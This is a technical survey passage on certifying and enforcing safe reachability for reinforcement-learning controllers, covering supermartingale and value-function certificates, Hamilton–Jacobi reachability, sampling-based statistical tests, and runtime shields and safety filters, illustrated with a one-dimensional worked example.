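The reach-avoid supermartingale is only one of several sets of conditions that prove safe reachability. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compare five. Two of them are the supermartingale and its version with a shrinking factor, which appear together here:

| Conditions | Functions needed | Main restriction | Convex |
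|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function plus ranking function | 2 | The system must have a chance of staying safe forever | yes |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale, either version | 1 | The system must stay in a known set | no |
| Discounted condition | 1 | Someone must choose a discount factor | yes, for a fixed factor |
| Two coupled functions | 2 | One of the functions must be bounded | yes |

Combining a barrier function with a ranking function is too strict for many tasks, because the barrier function must also show that a run stays safe after it reaches the goal. If the safe set is bounded and the noise is normally distributed, nearly every run eventually leaves the safe set. The combination then cannot prove any positive probability of success, even if most runs reach the goal before leaving.

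A reach-avoid supermartingale needs a set that the system never leaves under any noise. Otherwise the next state may lie where V is undefined, and the average in the last condition is then undefined too. The line example has such a set, since a point within 1.2 of zero moves to within 0.65 of it, but many systems have none. Cao and colleagues point out that the proof still works if V is at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the chosen set, which treats leaving the set as a failure.

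Convexity means that any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid. If the dynamics are polynomial, software can then search for polynomial certificates by solving a single optimisation problem. The conditions of Žikelić and colleagues are not convex, because V itself determines the states in which it must decrease.

All five sets of conditions are sound, but a policy can meet the required probability without having a certificate of a given type. For the discounted condition and the two coupled functions, a certificate is guaranteed to exist if there is only one starting state and p is strictly below the true probability. Nobody has established whether this also holds for a continuous set of starting states. Reversing the inequalities for the two coupled functions gives an upper bound on the probability of success, which could show whether p is low because of the policy.

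Cao and colleagues again found that p depends on the form of the certificate. For one system, they certified 0.15 with a polynomial of degree 8, 0.50 with degree 10 and 0.65 with degree 16. The search took at most about 18 seconds. The learner–verifier loop failed on this system and on another polynomial one. It succeeded on a linear system, where a reach-avoid supermartingale with two layers of four units proved 0.6 but not 0.8. One with two layers of eight units proved both. The loop also worked on a system with a sine term, to which the polynomial method does not apply. Every system had two state variables and the loop was limited to ten rounds, so these results do not show which approach is better on larger problems.

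### Discounted values as lower bounds

The discounted condition in this comparison has a close link to RL. It requires a bounded function h that is at most 1 in the goal set and at most 0 in the unsafe set. In every other state it must satisfy

h(x) ≤ γ · E[h(x')]

for some γ below 1. The probability of safe reachability from x is then at least h(x). Applying the inequality repeatedly until the run ends shows that h(x) is at most the discounted value of safe arrival, which never exceeds this probability.

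The value function for a reward of 1 on safe arrival satisfies the condition with equality, so an exact value function is a certificate. In the line example, it proves that the probability of safe arrival is at least 0.96 for γ = 0.99, as before, and at least 0.9996 for γ = 0.9999.

The inequality is also useful for inexact values because it removes the need to bound their error. If an estimate of the value function satisfies the inequality in every state, it is a valid lower bound, however far it is from the true values.

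### Value functions for policies that succeed with probability 1

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for every LTL property in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, but only for policies that satisfy the property with probability 1. They express a property through pairs of sets of states (A, B) and require every run that visits A infinitely often to also visit B infinitely often. For example, if A contains all states and B is the goal set, the system must keep returning to the goal. For more complex properties, the state also includes a finite memory of the run.

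The certificate for a pair is a Streett supermartingale, a nonnegative function W named after this type of requirement. On average, W falls by at least ε in states that are in A but not in B, does not rise in states outside both sets, and may rise by any amount in B. If a run visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often, W would eventually have to become negative, so such runs have probability 0.

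To obtain W from a value function, let U contain B and all states from which the system will never visit A or B again. The theorem has four conditions:

1. There is a set I that contains all starting states and that the system never leaves.
2. From every state in I, the system reaches U with probability 1.
3. From every state in I that is in A but not in B, the average time to reach U is at most some fixed number H.
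4. The reward is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere.

Then W = C − V is a certificate, where V is the policy's value function and C = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest value V can take.

The proof uses the Bellman equation. Outside U the reward is 0, so V(x) = γ · E[V(x')]. The average next value is therefore V(x)/γ, which is larger than V(x), so V rises on average at each step and W falls. If the average time to reach U is at most H, the average rise is at least (1 − γ) · γ^(H−1), which serves as ε.

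Arrival with probability 1 is not enough for this last step. For example, a point that doubles its distance from zero at each step eventually reaches a distance of 1 from every start except zero, but it takes longer the closer it starts to zero. The rise in V becomes arbitrarily small near zero, so no single ε works for all states. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because if the system reaches U with probability 1 from every state, the longest average time is finite.

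In the line example, we can take the goal set as U and the starting set |x| ≤ 0.8 as I, since the system never leaves either set. With γ = 0.99, W is 3.94 when the point is certain to arrive in exactly four steps and 1.00 when it is certain to arrive in one, so W is roughly the number of steps remaining. W proves arrival with probability 1, which a reach-avoid supermartingale cannot do when there is an unsafe set. The proof of safety comes from I, which contains no unsafe states. The theorem gives no method for finding such a set, and Abate and colleagues set this problem aside.

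The reward also depends on U, which may be hard to compute because it depends on where the policy eventually leads. The difficulty disappears when the property only requires repeated visits to a goal set, since U is then the goal set itself. For other cases, Abate and colleagues prove a second theorem with a positive reward in B and a penalty in the rest of A. It discounts only the steps that carry a reward or penalty. The reward must be large relative to the penalty, by a factor of at least

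(1/γ^(H+1) − 1) / (1 − γ)

where H now limits the average number of visits to A before the system reaches B. For γ = 0.99, the factor is about 8 for H = 7 but 2.3 million for H = 1,000. Since some steps have no discount, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction at every step, and how well RL algorithms would learn these values is an open question.

### Tests on a finite grid

Abate and colleagues tested both theorems on a maze of 20 by 20 cells. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. They used eight LTL properties, including "reach region b and never enter a hole". For each property, they chose one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They solved the Bellman equations exactly and checked the resulting certificates in every state that the policy can reach.

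The certificates were valid for all eight successful policies and invalid for the other eight. PRISM confirmed that the successful policies succeed with probability 1 and found that the others succeed with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83. The experiments confirm the theorems, but on a finite model PRISM can compute these probabilities without a certificate. The approach would be most useful in continuous spaces, which Abate and colleagues leave for future work.

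There, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and C minus an approximate value function may not be a certificate. If each estimate can be off by e, the estimated average change over one step can be off by 2e, which can cancel the guaranteed fall of W even when the estimates look accurate. Suppose the system never leaves U once it arrives, and the average time to reach U can be as long as 100 steps. Even with the best choice of γ, the guaranteed fall is then only about 0.4% of the range of V, so errors of 0.2% can make the check fail. The errors must also be small in every state, so a small average error is not enough.

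The conditions on W therefore have to be checked directly, for example with the grid and margin of the learner–verifier loop, which again requires known dynamics and few state variables. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds however the network was trained, and nobody has to verify the theorem's assumptions about arrival times. If it fails, the cause may be the policy, the estimated values or a margin that is too wide. Abate and colleagues consider it an open question how to diagnose and correct errors in the estimated values.

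## Learning safe sets and testing them by sampling

The grid used to check a certificate function grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Another approach is to learn the set of states from which the system succeeds and then test this set with simulated runs. The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the engineer wants to rule out, not on the number of variables.

### The worst margin along a run

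Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, scores a run by its worst moment instead of a sum of rewards, so many good steps cannot compensate for one crash. Let g(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. A run's score is the smallest g(s_t) along it, and the value V(s) is the best score that any policy can achieve starting from s. If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the system safe when it starts from s.

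Safe reachability needs a second margin, l(s), which is positive inside the goal set. A run then scores

max over t of min{l(s_t), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(s_t)}

This is positive exactly when the run enters the goal set at some time and has been safe until then.

Engineers traditionally compute V by solving a differential equation on a grid. According to Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, this works for up to about five continuous variables. RL could avoid the grid, but the Bellman equation for safety,

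V(s) = min{g(s), max_a V(s')}

does not define a contraction. Consider a state with margin 1 that always leads back to itself. The equation becomes V = min(1, V), which every number up to 1 satisfies.

### Discounted updates

In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{g(s), max_a V(s')}

*λ-Reachability* (2026) applies such equations to humanoid robots. For the state that leads back to itself, the only solution is now V = 1. More generally, |min{g, b} − min{g, c}| is at most |b − c|, and taking the maximum over actions does not increase the largest difference either. Each application of the operator therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

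Hsu and colleagues extend the update to safe reachability. With signs chosen so that positive values mean success, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{l(s), g(s)} + γ · min{g(s), max{l(s), max_a V(s')}}

This is also a contraction in the maximum norm, as Tsitsiklis's proof requires, so tabular Q-learning converges to the solution under the usual conditions. The theorem covers a finite grid with deterministic transitions that approximate the real dynamics.

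The two discounted values err in opposite directions. Suppose a system has a safety margin of 1 for 100 steps and then crashes, with a margin of −1 from then on. The discounted safety value at the start is 1 − 2γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.27 for γ = 0.99, so the state looks safe although the crash is certain. The set where the reach-avoid value is positive can leave out states from which success is possible. Hsu and colleagues prove that this set contains only states from which success is possible, and that it grows towards the full set of such states as γ approaches 1.

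In the line example, we can use the margins g = 1 − |x| and l = 0.15 − |x| and let an opponent choose the noise. The policy succeeds from every start with |x| below 1. At γ = 0.9, the reach-avoid value is positive only for |x| below 0.375, a region that excludes more than half of the permitted starts. At γ = 0.99, the value is positive for |x| up to 0.991.

Other discounts avoid this loss. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) multiplies the margins at step t by γᵗ, which never changes their sign. The value is then positive exactly where success is possible within the time limit, for any γ. But it can be so small that a slight estimation error reverses its sign. For example, at γ = 0.99, arrival after 500 steps with a margin of 0.05 has a value of 0.0003. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also proposes a contraction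 operator that preserves the true set.

Margins are less suitable for random environments because a positive average can hide frequent crashes. If half of all runs crash with a margin of −0.1 and the rest succeed with a margin of 1, the average is 0.45. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines a contraction whose fixed point is a lower bound on the probability of safe reachability.

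### Errors in the neural version

When a network replaces the table, an update again shifts estimates in other states, and the convergence proof no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the rate of false successes, where the network predicts success from a state but its own policy fails there. The rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a car with three state variables, 20% for a lunar lander with six, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars, also with six.

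The new objective still helped training. In a task with two thin obstacles, agents that minimised a sum of costs often hit the obstacles, while the reach-avoid agent's policy was correct from most states. Hsu and colleagues had to raise γ gradually, because training that started at 0.99 was extremely slow and did not learn the values well.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi differential equation at randomly chosen states and times, which requires knowing the system's equations of motion. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on problems with nine and ten state variables. However, a small average error in the equation does not prove that the resulting safe set is correct.

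### Shrinking a learned safe set

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use simulation to correct such a set. A learned value function Ṽ also defines a policy, which steers towards higher values. If that policy fails from a state that Ṽ rates as safe, the state should not be in the set. Their algorithm searches for a threshold δ:

1. Draw N random states with Ṽ(s) > δ and simulate the policy from each. In the first round, all states qualify.
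2. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest Ṽ among the failed starts and repeat with new states.
3. If no run fails, return the set of states with Ṽ(s) > δ.

The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a theory of how well a solution that satisfies N random constraints satisfies constraints it has not seen. With confidence at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the returned set is unsafe if

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

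Lin and Bansal use ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives 75,683 runs per round. The algorithm usually stops after three or four rounds. Their proof treats the last round as the only one, but each extra round adds another chance that a bad set passes. Over ten rounds, the probability that a bad set passes is at most 10β, or 10⁻¹⁵, so the correction is negligible here.

The loss of volume depends on how good the network is:

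| Task | State variables | Share of the learned safe set lost |
|---|---|---|
| A car avoids a circle | 3 | 0% |
| A car reaches a circle | 3 | 10% |
| Three cars avoid each other | 9 | 26% |

In the nine-variable task, a further million simulated runs from the corrected set failed at a rate of five per million, although the guarantee allows 1,000 per million, so part of the volume removed by the correction was probably safe. A single threshold excludes more states than necessary because one badly learned region raises δ everywhere. Lin and Bansal addressed this for a deliberately undertrained car network whose errors were concentrated around one heading. They sorted the states into ten groups by predicted margin and gave each group its own threshold, which increased the certified volume by 35%.

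### Allowing some failures

A single failed run is enough to raise the threshold, so larger samples tend to certify smaller sets. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), the same researchers allow k failures among N runs. The share of unsafe states is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

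where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. For the three cars, lowering the required safety from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81. One such set had 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs.

Lin and Bansal also derive the formula from conformal prediction, which compares the ranks of scores. If 99 calibration runs and one new run come from the same distribution, the new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has the worst score with probability 1%. This 1% is an average over calibration sets. For 5% of them, the probability that a new run scores worse than all 99 is above 3%. The formula with β accounts for this variation.

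Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found a mistake in this derivation. Conformal prediction requires the error rate to be fixed in advance, but Lin and Bansal calculate it from the number of failures they observe. Correcting for every possible number of failures makes the bound looser. In 1,500 runs of an oscillator with two state variables, with β = 10⁻⁹, the average error bound was 2.8% with corrected conformal prediction and 2.3% with the holdout method, which tests the set on fresh data. The holdout method uses the formula above, so Lin and Bansal's numbers remain valid if they fixed the set before the test runs. If they chose it from 1,000 candidate thresholds using the same runs, β would rise from 10⁻¹⁶ to at most 10⁻¹³.

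The formula cannot make up for a bad network. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, no part of the learned set met a limit of ε = 10⁻⁴. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on margins observed in simulation, and the certified share rose from 0 to 0.19.

### Testing a finished policy directly

A finished policy can be tested in the same way without any value function. The engineer draws independent starts, runs the policy and counts failures. If the true failure probability is at least p, then N runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 1% for p = 0.001 gives N = 4,603. After 4,603 successes, the engineer can therefore state with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. Rarer failures require proportionally more runs, but higher confidence is cheap:

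| Failure probability ruled out | Runs for 99% confidence | Runs for 99.9999% confidence | Time for 99%, at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 13,809 | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 138,149 | 32 days |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million | 9 years |

All of these runs must succeed. If the engineer plans to tolerate one failure, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 6,600 runs instead of 4,603. A fast simulator makes the last row practical, but the result then applies to the simulator, not the real system, and errors in the simulated physics can matter more than the sampling error.

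### Looking for rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose the noise in the line example were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.12. From x = 0.8 the policy moves the point to 0.4, so a push of at least 0.6, or five standard deviations, carries it into the unsafe set at the first step. The probability of such a push is about one in 3.5 million. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% would take about 350 million ordinary simulations.

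Now draw the pushes from a normal distribution centred on 0.6 instead of 0. About half of them cause a failure, and each failure counts with the weight

(density of the push under the real noise) / (density under the test noise)

The average weight, with successful runs counted as zero, equals the true failure probability in expectation. About 570 simulations now give the same accuracy.

The method requires the density of the real noise and a good guess about how failures happen. If the policy also fails after a series of small pushes in the other direction, the shifted noise will hardly ever produce those failures. The estimate will then usually be too low but look precise. Each run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so when runs are long, a few of them can dominate the result.

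Adversarial search looks for the starting states and disturbances with the smallest safety margin, without estimating probabilities. A single failure disproves a claim that every run succeeds and shows the engineer what to fix. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues took states from which the attacking car won against the learned defender. They tried 59,049 fixed action sequences for the defender, with a second round if the outcome was still undecided. The defender could beat the attacker from 33% of the sampled states, so testing only against the learned defender had made the attacker look much stronger than it was.

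However, a search that finds no failures does not bound the failure probability unless it is exhaustive. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the open problems in verifying RL policies.

### What a passed test covers

The bound applies to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. A controller may fail more often in use if it faces different starting states or stronger wind. Smith and colleagues state that the certificates for their drone controller hold for the states they sampled, not for the states the drone encounters in flight. For the same reason, *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) ties its guarantee to the policy that collected the data, so the engineer has to test again if the policy changes.

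The guarantee covers only the tested run length. Even if 500-step runs fail with a probability of at most 0.1%, the policy could still fail every time at step 501. Within the tested length, the bound needs no correction for the number of steps, because one score for the whole run, such as its smallest margin, covers every step.

An average over starts can hide a start that always fails. Suppose a neural controller on the line failed from every position between 0.7999 and 0.8. A test with 4,603 uniformly drawn starts would have a 75% chance of missing this interval. The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, since the interval contains only 0.006% of starts, but it would not help an operator who always starts there. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) similarly points out that a set can contain a new sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full reachable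 set.

Testing each region separately gives a stronger result than bounding the average, but the number of runs is then no longer independent of dimension. Splitting the starting points on the line into 16 intervals and requiring 99% confidence in all 16 bounds at once takes 7,375 runs per interval, or 118,000 in total. Six variables with ten intervals each give a million regions, which take about 18 billion runs in total.

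Tuning on the test data invalidates the bound. If 1,000 policies each fail with a probability of exactly 0.1%, each has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-run test, so about ten would pass even if every policy had its own fresh runs. An engineer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 1% chance of passing by the number of policies, but with 1,000 policies, each then needs 11,508 runs. It is simpler to tune on one set of runs and test the final policy once on another.

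Repeated inspection causes a similar problem, since an engineer who checks the results every day can stop on a lucky one. The gambler argument behind supermartingale certificates provides a test that allows repeated inspection. The gambler starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the failure probability is at least 0.1%. Each successful run multiplies the money by 0.9995/0.999, and each failure halves it. If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, so the probability of ever reaching €100 is at most 1%. The engineer can therefore look after every run and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches €100. This takes about 9,200 runs without a failure, about twice the original 4,603, but each failure adds about 1,400 runs instead of ending the test.

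### Results from 2025 and 2026

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, verified the largest systems. They improve DeepReach by simulating many random control sequences from a state, keeping the best one and using its margin as a training label. They then correct the learned set with the method of Lin and Bansal. At ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the binomial formula requires at least 36,823 successful runs. The table shows the share of the state space that passed:

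| System | State variables | Original DeepReach | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 76% |
| Quadrotor near a column | 13 | 71% | 94% |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38% | 97% |

The car was the hardest of the three to learn, despite having the fewest variables. For a simpler drone, Feng and colleagues could compute the true safe set on a grid. It filled 26.2% of the state space, and their method certified 24.6%. But the guarantees for the systems in the table cover only one second of motion. The quadrotor result also looks stronger than it is, because the collision states fill only 3% of the state space.

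Smith and colleagues certify safe reachability for a drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone has to overtake another before a gate. Before the flight, they certify a rough set of safe states. During the flight, they find the point on the set's boundary closest to the current state and shrink a ball of starting states around that point until all 158 simulated runs from the ball succeed. Because they run this part of the test during the flight, they are limited to 158 runs and to a failure probability of 10% with 99.9% confidence.

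Their certificate for the whole state space has a gap. The certificate uses 158 pairs of nearby starts to bound how far two runs drift apart at each step. These bounds must hold at all 30 steps together, but the proof treats each step separately. With one variable per step, the scenario formula of Smith and colleagues requires 739 pairs instead of 158.

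## Enforcing safety while the policy runs

Engineers use tests and certificates to evaluate a policy before deployment. A shield checks every action while the system runs and replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. The guarantee then depends on the shield and its model of the environment, not on the network, so the network can be any size and can keep learning without affecting the proof.

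### A shield for the line example

The point moves to x + u + w, where the noise w is at most 0.05 in size. A shield permits only actions with |x + u| ≤ 0.95 and replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one. This keeps |x| within 1, whatever the network outputs. |x| can equal 1, where the unsafe set begins, only if the noise takes its most extreme value, which has probability 0.

The learned policy u = −0.5x never triggers this shield. A network that always proposes u = x triggers it, and the shield eventually keeps the point's distance from zero between 0.9 and 1. A network that proposes u = 0.5 − x never triggers it either, but the point stays between 0.45 and 0.55 and never reaches the goal.

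The shield also needs a set that the system can stay in. Suppose the actuator could move the point by at most 0.03 per step. From 0.99 it could bring the point back only to 0.96, and noise of 0.05 could then carry it to 1.01. A smaller set would not help, because the noise could still push the point outwards by more than the actuator could bring it back at every step.

### Shields for finite models

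*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes such a set by solving a game on a finite model. In each round the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The environment wins if the run ever violates the safety requirement. The algorithm starts with all states that do not themselves violate the requirement. It then repeatedly deletes any state where every action could lead outside the remaining set, until there are none left to delete. In the states that remain, the shield permits exactly the actions that cannot lead out of the set.

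One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

Solving the game requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A shield can therefore rule out accidents that a learner would almost never see in its data, provided that the model includes them. If the noise were unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the game on the line would have no solution.

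The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions (pre-shielding) or replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them (post-shielding). In both cases, the shield and the environment together form a new MDP. Tabular convergence proofs still apply if the agent observes the shield's internal state and the rule for replacing actions never changes.

Computing the shields took at most two seconds for the water tank, two grid worlds and a simple driving task with a DQN agent. The shielded car never crashed during training, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. Shielded agents earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones in all experiments. However, these models were tiny, with only 602 states in the game for the water tank. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete domains.

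### Grids for continuous states

For a continuous system, one can divide the state space into cells and solve the same game on them. An action is permitted in a cell only if it is safe from every state in that cell. The hard part is finding which cells the system can enter next.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, do this by simulation. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a ball hitting the ground. In their main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing but can hit it only when it is at least four metres up. For each cell and action, the method simulates a regular pattern of starting points and records where they end up. The table compares this with JuliaReach, one of the ARCH tools:

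| How the next cells are found | Cell width | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 points per coordinate | 0.02 | 2 minutes | A test run failed |
| Simulation, 4 points per coordinate | 0.02 | 2 minutes | No failure in testing |
| Simulation, 4 points per coordinate | 0.01 | 19 minutes | No failure in testing |
| JuliaReach, coarse time step | 0.01 | 24.5 hours | No safe strategy found for the start |
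| JuliaReach, fine time step | 0.01 | 41 hours | Proved safe |

The tests used an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent might rarely attempt actions that the shield has to block. A million episodes without a failure put the failure probability per episode below about five in a million, with 99% confidence. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because simulated points can miss a cell that the system can enter, and a dangerous action then counts as safe in the game.

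*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the method and merges neighbouring cells into a compact decision tree. It samples the noise at random from the simulator, so it can miss rare outcomes unless the user takes enough samples. The compression saves memory, but the tool must first process the full grid. With four points per coordinate, a system with k coordinates needs 4ᵏ simulations per cell and action.

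### Barrier functions and backup controllers

A barrier-function filter avoids the grid by using a formula for the safe set. Let h(x) be positive inside the set and zero on its edge. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

h(x') ≥ (1 − η) · h(x)

for a chosen η between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it will not be negative at the next step either. In the line example we can take h = 1 − |x|. With the worst noise, the condition becomes

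|x + u| ≤ 0.95 − (1 − η)(1 − |x|)

With η = 1, the filter is the shield described earlier. With η = 0.5, it lets a point at 0.5 move only as far as 0.7 before noise, which slows the approach to the edge.

For many systems, the filter only has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Finding the function h is harder. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as constructing an h whose safe set the system can stay in despite its limited actuators.

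A predictive filter computes only the part of the safe set it needs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that simulate the system forward, or optimise a trajectory, before allowing an action. In one version, the filter checks whether a backup controller could still bring the system to a safe resting place after the proposed action. If not, the backup controller takes over at once.

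Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a wall 62 metres away and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. The network proposes keeping this speed for another second. That would leave 42 metres, so the filter accepts. At the next decision, the same proposal would leave only 22 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall. The filter had checked one step earlier that braking from this point would work. This method requires a simulation at every decision, and a weak backup controller makes the filter reject actions that a better one could have recovered from.

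### The cost in reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce long-run reward. Their theorem requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of safe states it can stay in. If an agent learns with this filter, an optimal policy for the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. The learning algorithm also keeps any convergence guarantee it already has, but a deep RL algorithm without one does not gain one from the filter.

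Practical filters are rarely perfect, and their effect on performance can depend on whether the agent trains with them. In a cruise-control task, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average cost of 11,371 for an agent that received its shield only after training, compared with 6,912 for an agent that trained with the shield. An agent trained without a shield may rely on actions that the shield later blocks.

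Training with a filter can stall because the agent may get no signal about how to change its proposals. On the line, every proposal beyond the limit leads to the same executed action and the same reward. This effect stalled 4 of 10 training runs in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026), and a penalty on the size of the filter's corrections solved the problem.

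The filter also has to stay on after training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a robot trained with only a barrier filter did much worse once the filter was removed. A policy trained with both the filter and a matching safety reward reached its goal without the filter.

### Why reaching the goal is harder to enforce

A safety violation happens at a definite moment, so a shield can prevent it by rejecting the action that would make it unavoidable. But a run can fail to reach its goal without any single action being wrong. For example, the point on the line can stay near 0.5 forever, even though at every step it could still go to the goal at the next one.

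A safety filter can even keep a system from reaching its goal. When a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round obstacle, the filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the obstacle. If the robot, the centre of the obstacle and the goal lie on one line, no motion remains and the robot stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and runs that drift away. Its method for linear systems tunes the controller and the filter together on simulated runs. In the paper's obstacle experiments, this removed resting points that attracted nearby runs, but it does not prove that every run reaches the goal.

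Adding a deadline turns reaching a goal into a safety requirement. If the policy violates "reach the goal within 20 steps", it does so at a definite moment, so a shield can enforce the requirement if its model counts the steps and some strategy meets the deadline under all possible noise.

A shield can also require progress toward the goal. On the line, when the point is outside the goal set, the shield could permit an action only if |x + u| is at most 0.1 or at most |x| − 0.1. In the first case the point lands in the goal set, and in the second its distance from zero falls by at least 0.05, so it reaches the goal set within 13 steps from any start. The learned policy always satisfies this rule, but the network that holds the point near 0.5 does not. The rule is another form of certificate function, and is just as hard to find for complex systems. It also forbids waiting, which a pure safety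 shield allows.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the noise in the line example is really ±0.2. The learned policy is still safe, since |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.2 is at most 0.6 for every permitted start. But the proof that every run reaches the goal fails, because constant noise of 0.2 holds the point at 0.4 forever. If the noise is still uniform and independent, the point reaches the goal with probability 1, because from the second step on it has at least a 12.5% chance of getting there at each step.

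The shield does worse, because its limit of 0.95 now lets the point reach 1.15. If a network keeps outputting actions at the limit, the point enters the unsafe set with probability 37.5% at each step. If an engineer had assumed noise of ±0.2 from the start, the limit would have been just under 0.8. The shield would then have been safe, but it would also have blocked some harmless actions.

Kushwaha and Biron show how a learned model can fail this way. Their barrier filter predicts the next state with a model fitted to data and adds a safety margin for the model's errors. They set the margin to cover about 95% of the errors on data collected by one policy. On the states and actions of newly trained policies for simulated quadrotors, it covered as little as 3% of the errors.

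The cause was too little random variation in the actions of the policy that collected the data. Only about 3% of the actions' variance was independent of the state, so the fit could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy chose it. For one of the four motors, even the direction of the modeled effect was wrong. Collecting data with much more random variation raised the coverage to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating only the margin made it 5 to 13 times larger, which left the quadrotor too little control to satisfy its altitude limits.

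Kushwaha and Biron therefore test the policy and filter together on fresh episodes, similar to the tests in the previous section. The resulting bound on unsafe episodes does not depend on the model. Adding the filter after training increased the number of policies that passed from 78 to 114 out of 120. On simulated walking and running tasks, however, the filtered policies still broke the speed limit on up to 2.4% of steps, and a margin large enough to pass the test eliminated most of the reward.

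### Certificates for a family of models

An engineer who knows only the range of a parameter can try to prove the property for the whole range. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats the unknown parameter as an extra state coordinate that never changes. A supermartingale certificate, a function whose value must fall on average as the system runs, then depends on both the state and the parameter. If it meets its conditions everywhere, the guarantee holds for every parameter value in the range.

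On the line, suppose the noise is ±b, with b unknown. If b is below 0.075, every step outside the goal set reduces the distance from zero by at least some fixed amount, so one certificate proves that every run reaches the goal set for all such b. Safety holds over a much wider range, up to b = 0.5, because a point within 1 of zero moves to within 0.5 + b of zero, which is at most 1.

Their algorithm cuts the parameter range into boxes and searches for polynomial certificates. For each box, it establishes that some strategy reaches the goal with the required probability, establishes that no strategy exceeds that probability, or leaves the box undecided. They tested it on three versions of a random walk with one state variable. With the faster of two solvers for each version, it took 83 to 144 seconds to reduce the undecided share of the range to at most 15%. Reducing that share to 12.5% took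 longer than the 15-minute limit on one version.

The method needs polynomial dynamics, which excludes most neural policies. The strategies it finds may also depend on the uncertain parameter, so using them can require knowing its value. Since the parameter is constant during a run, the proof does not automatically cover a motor that wears out during one.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can also check its assumptions while it runs. On the line, a monitor can compute the noise after each step as w = x' − x − u. If the real noise is ±0.2, it exceeds the assumed bound of 0.05 with probability 75% at each step, so the chance of missing the change for four steps in a row is 0.4%. With exact measurements there are no false alarms. The alarm can still come too late, because if the shield has let the point move to its limit of 0.95, the first outward push above 0.05 causes the accident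 at the same step that it triggers the alarm.

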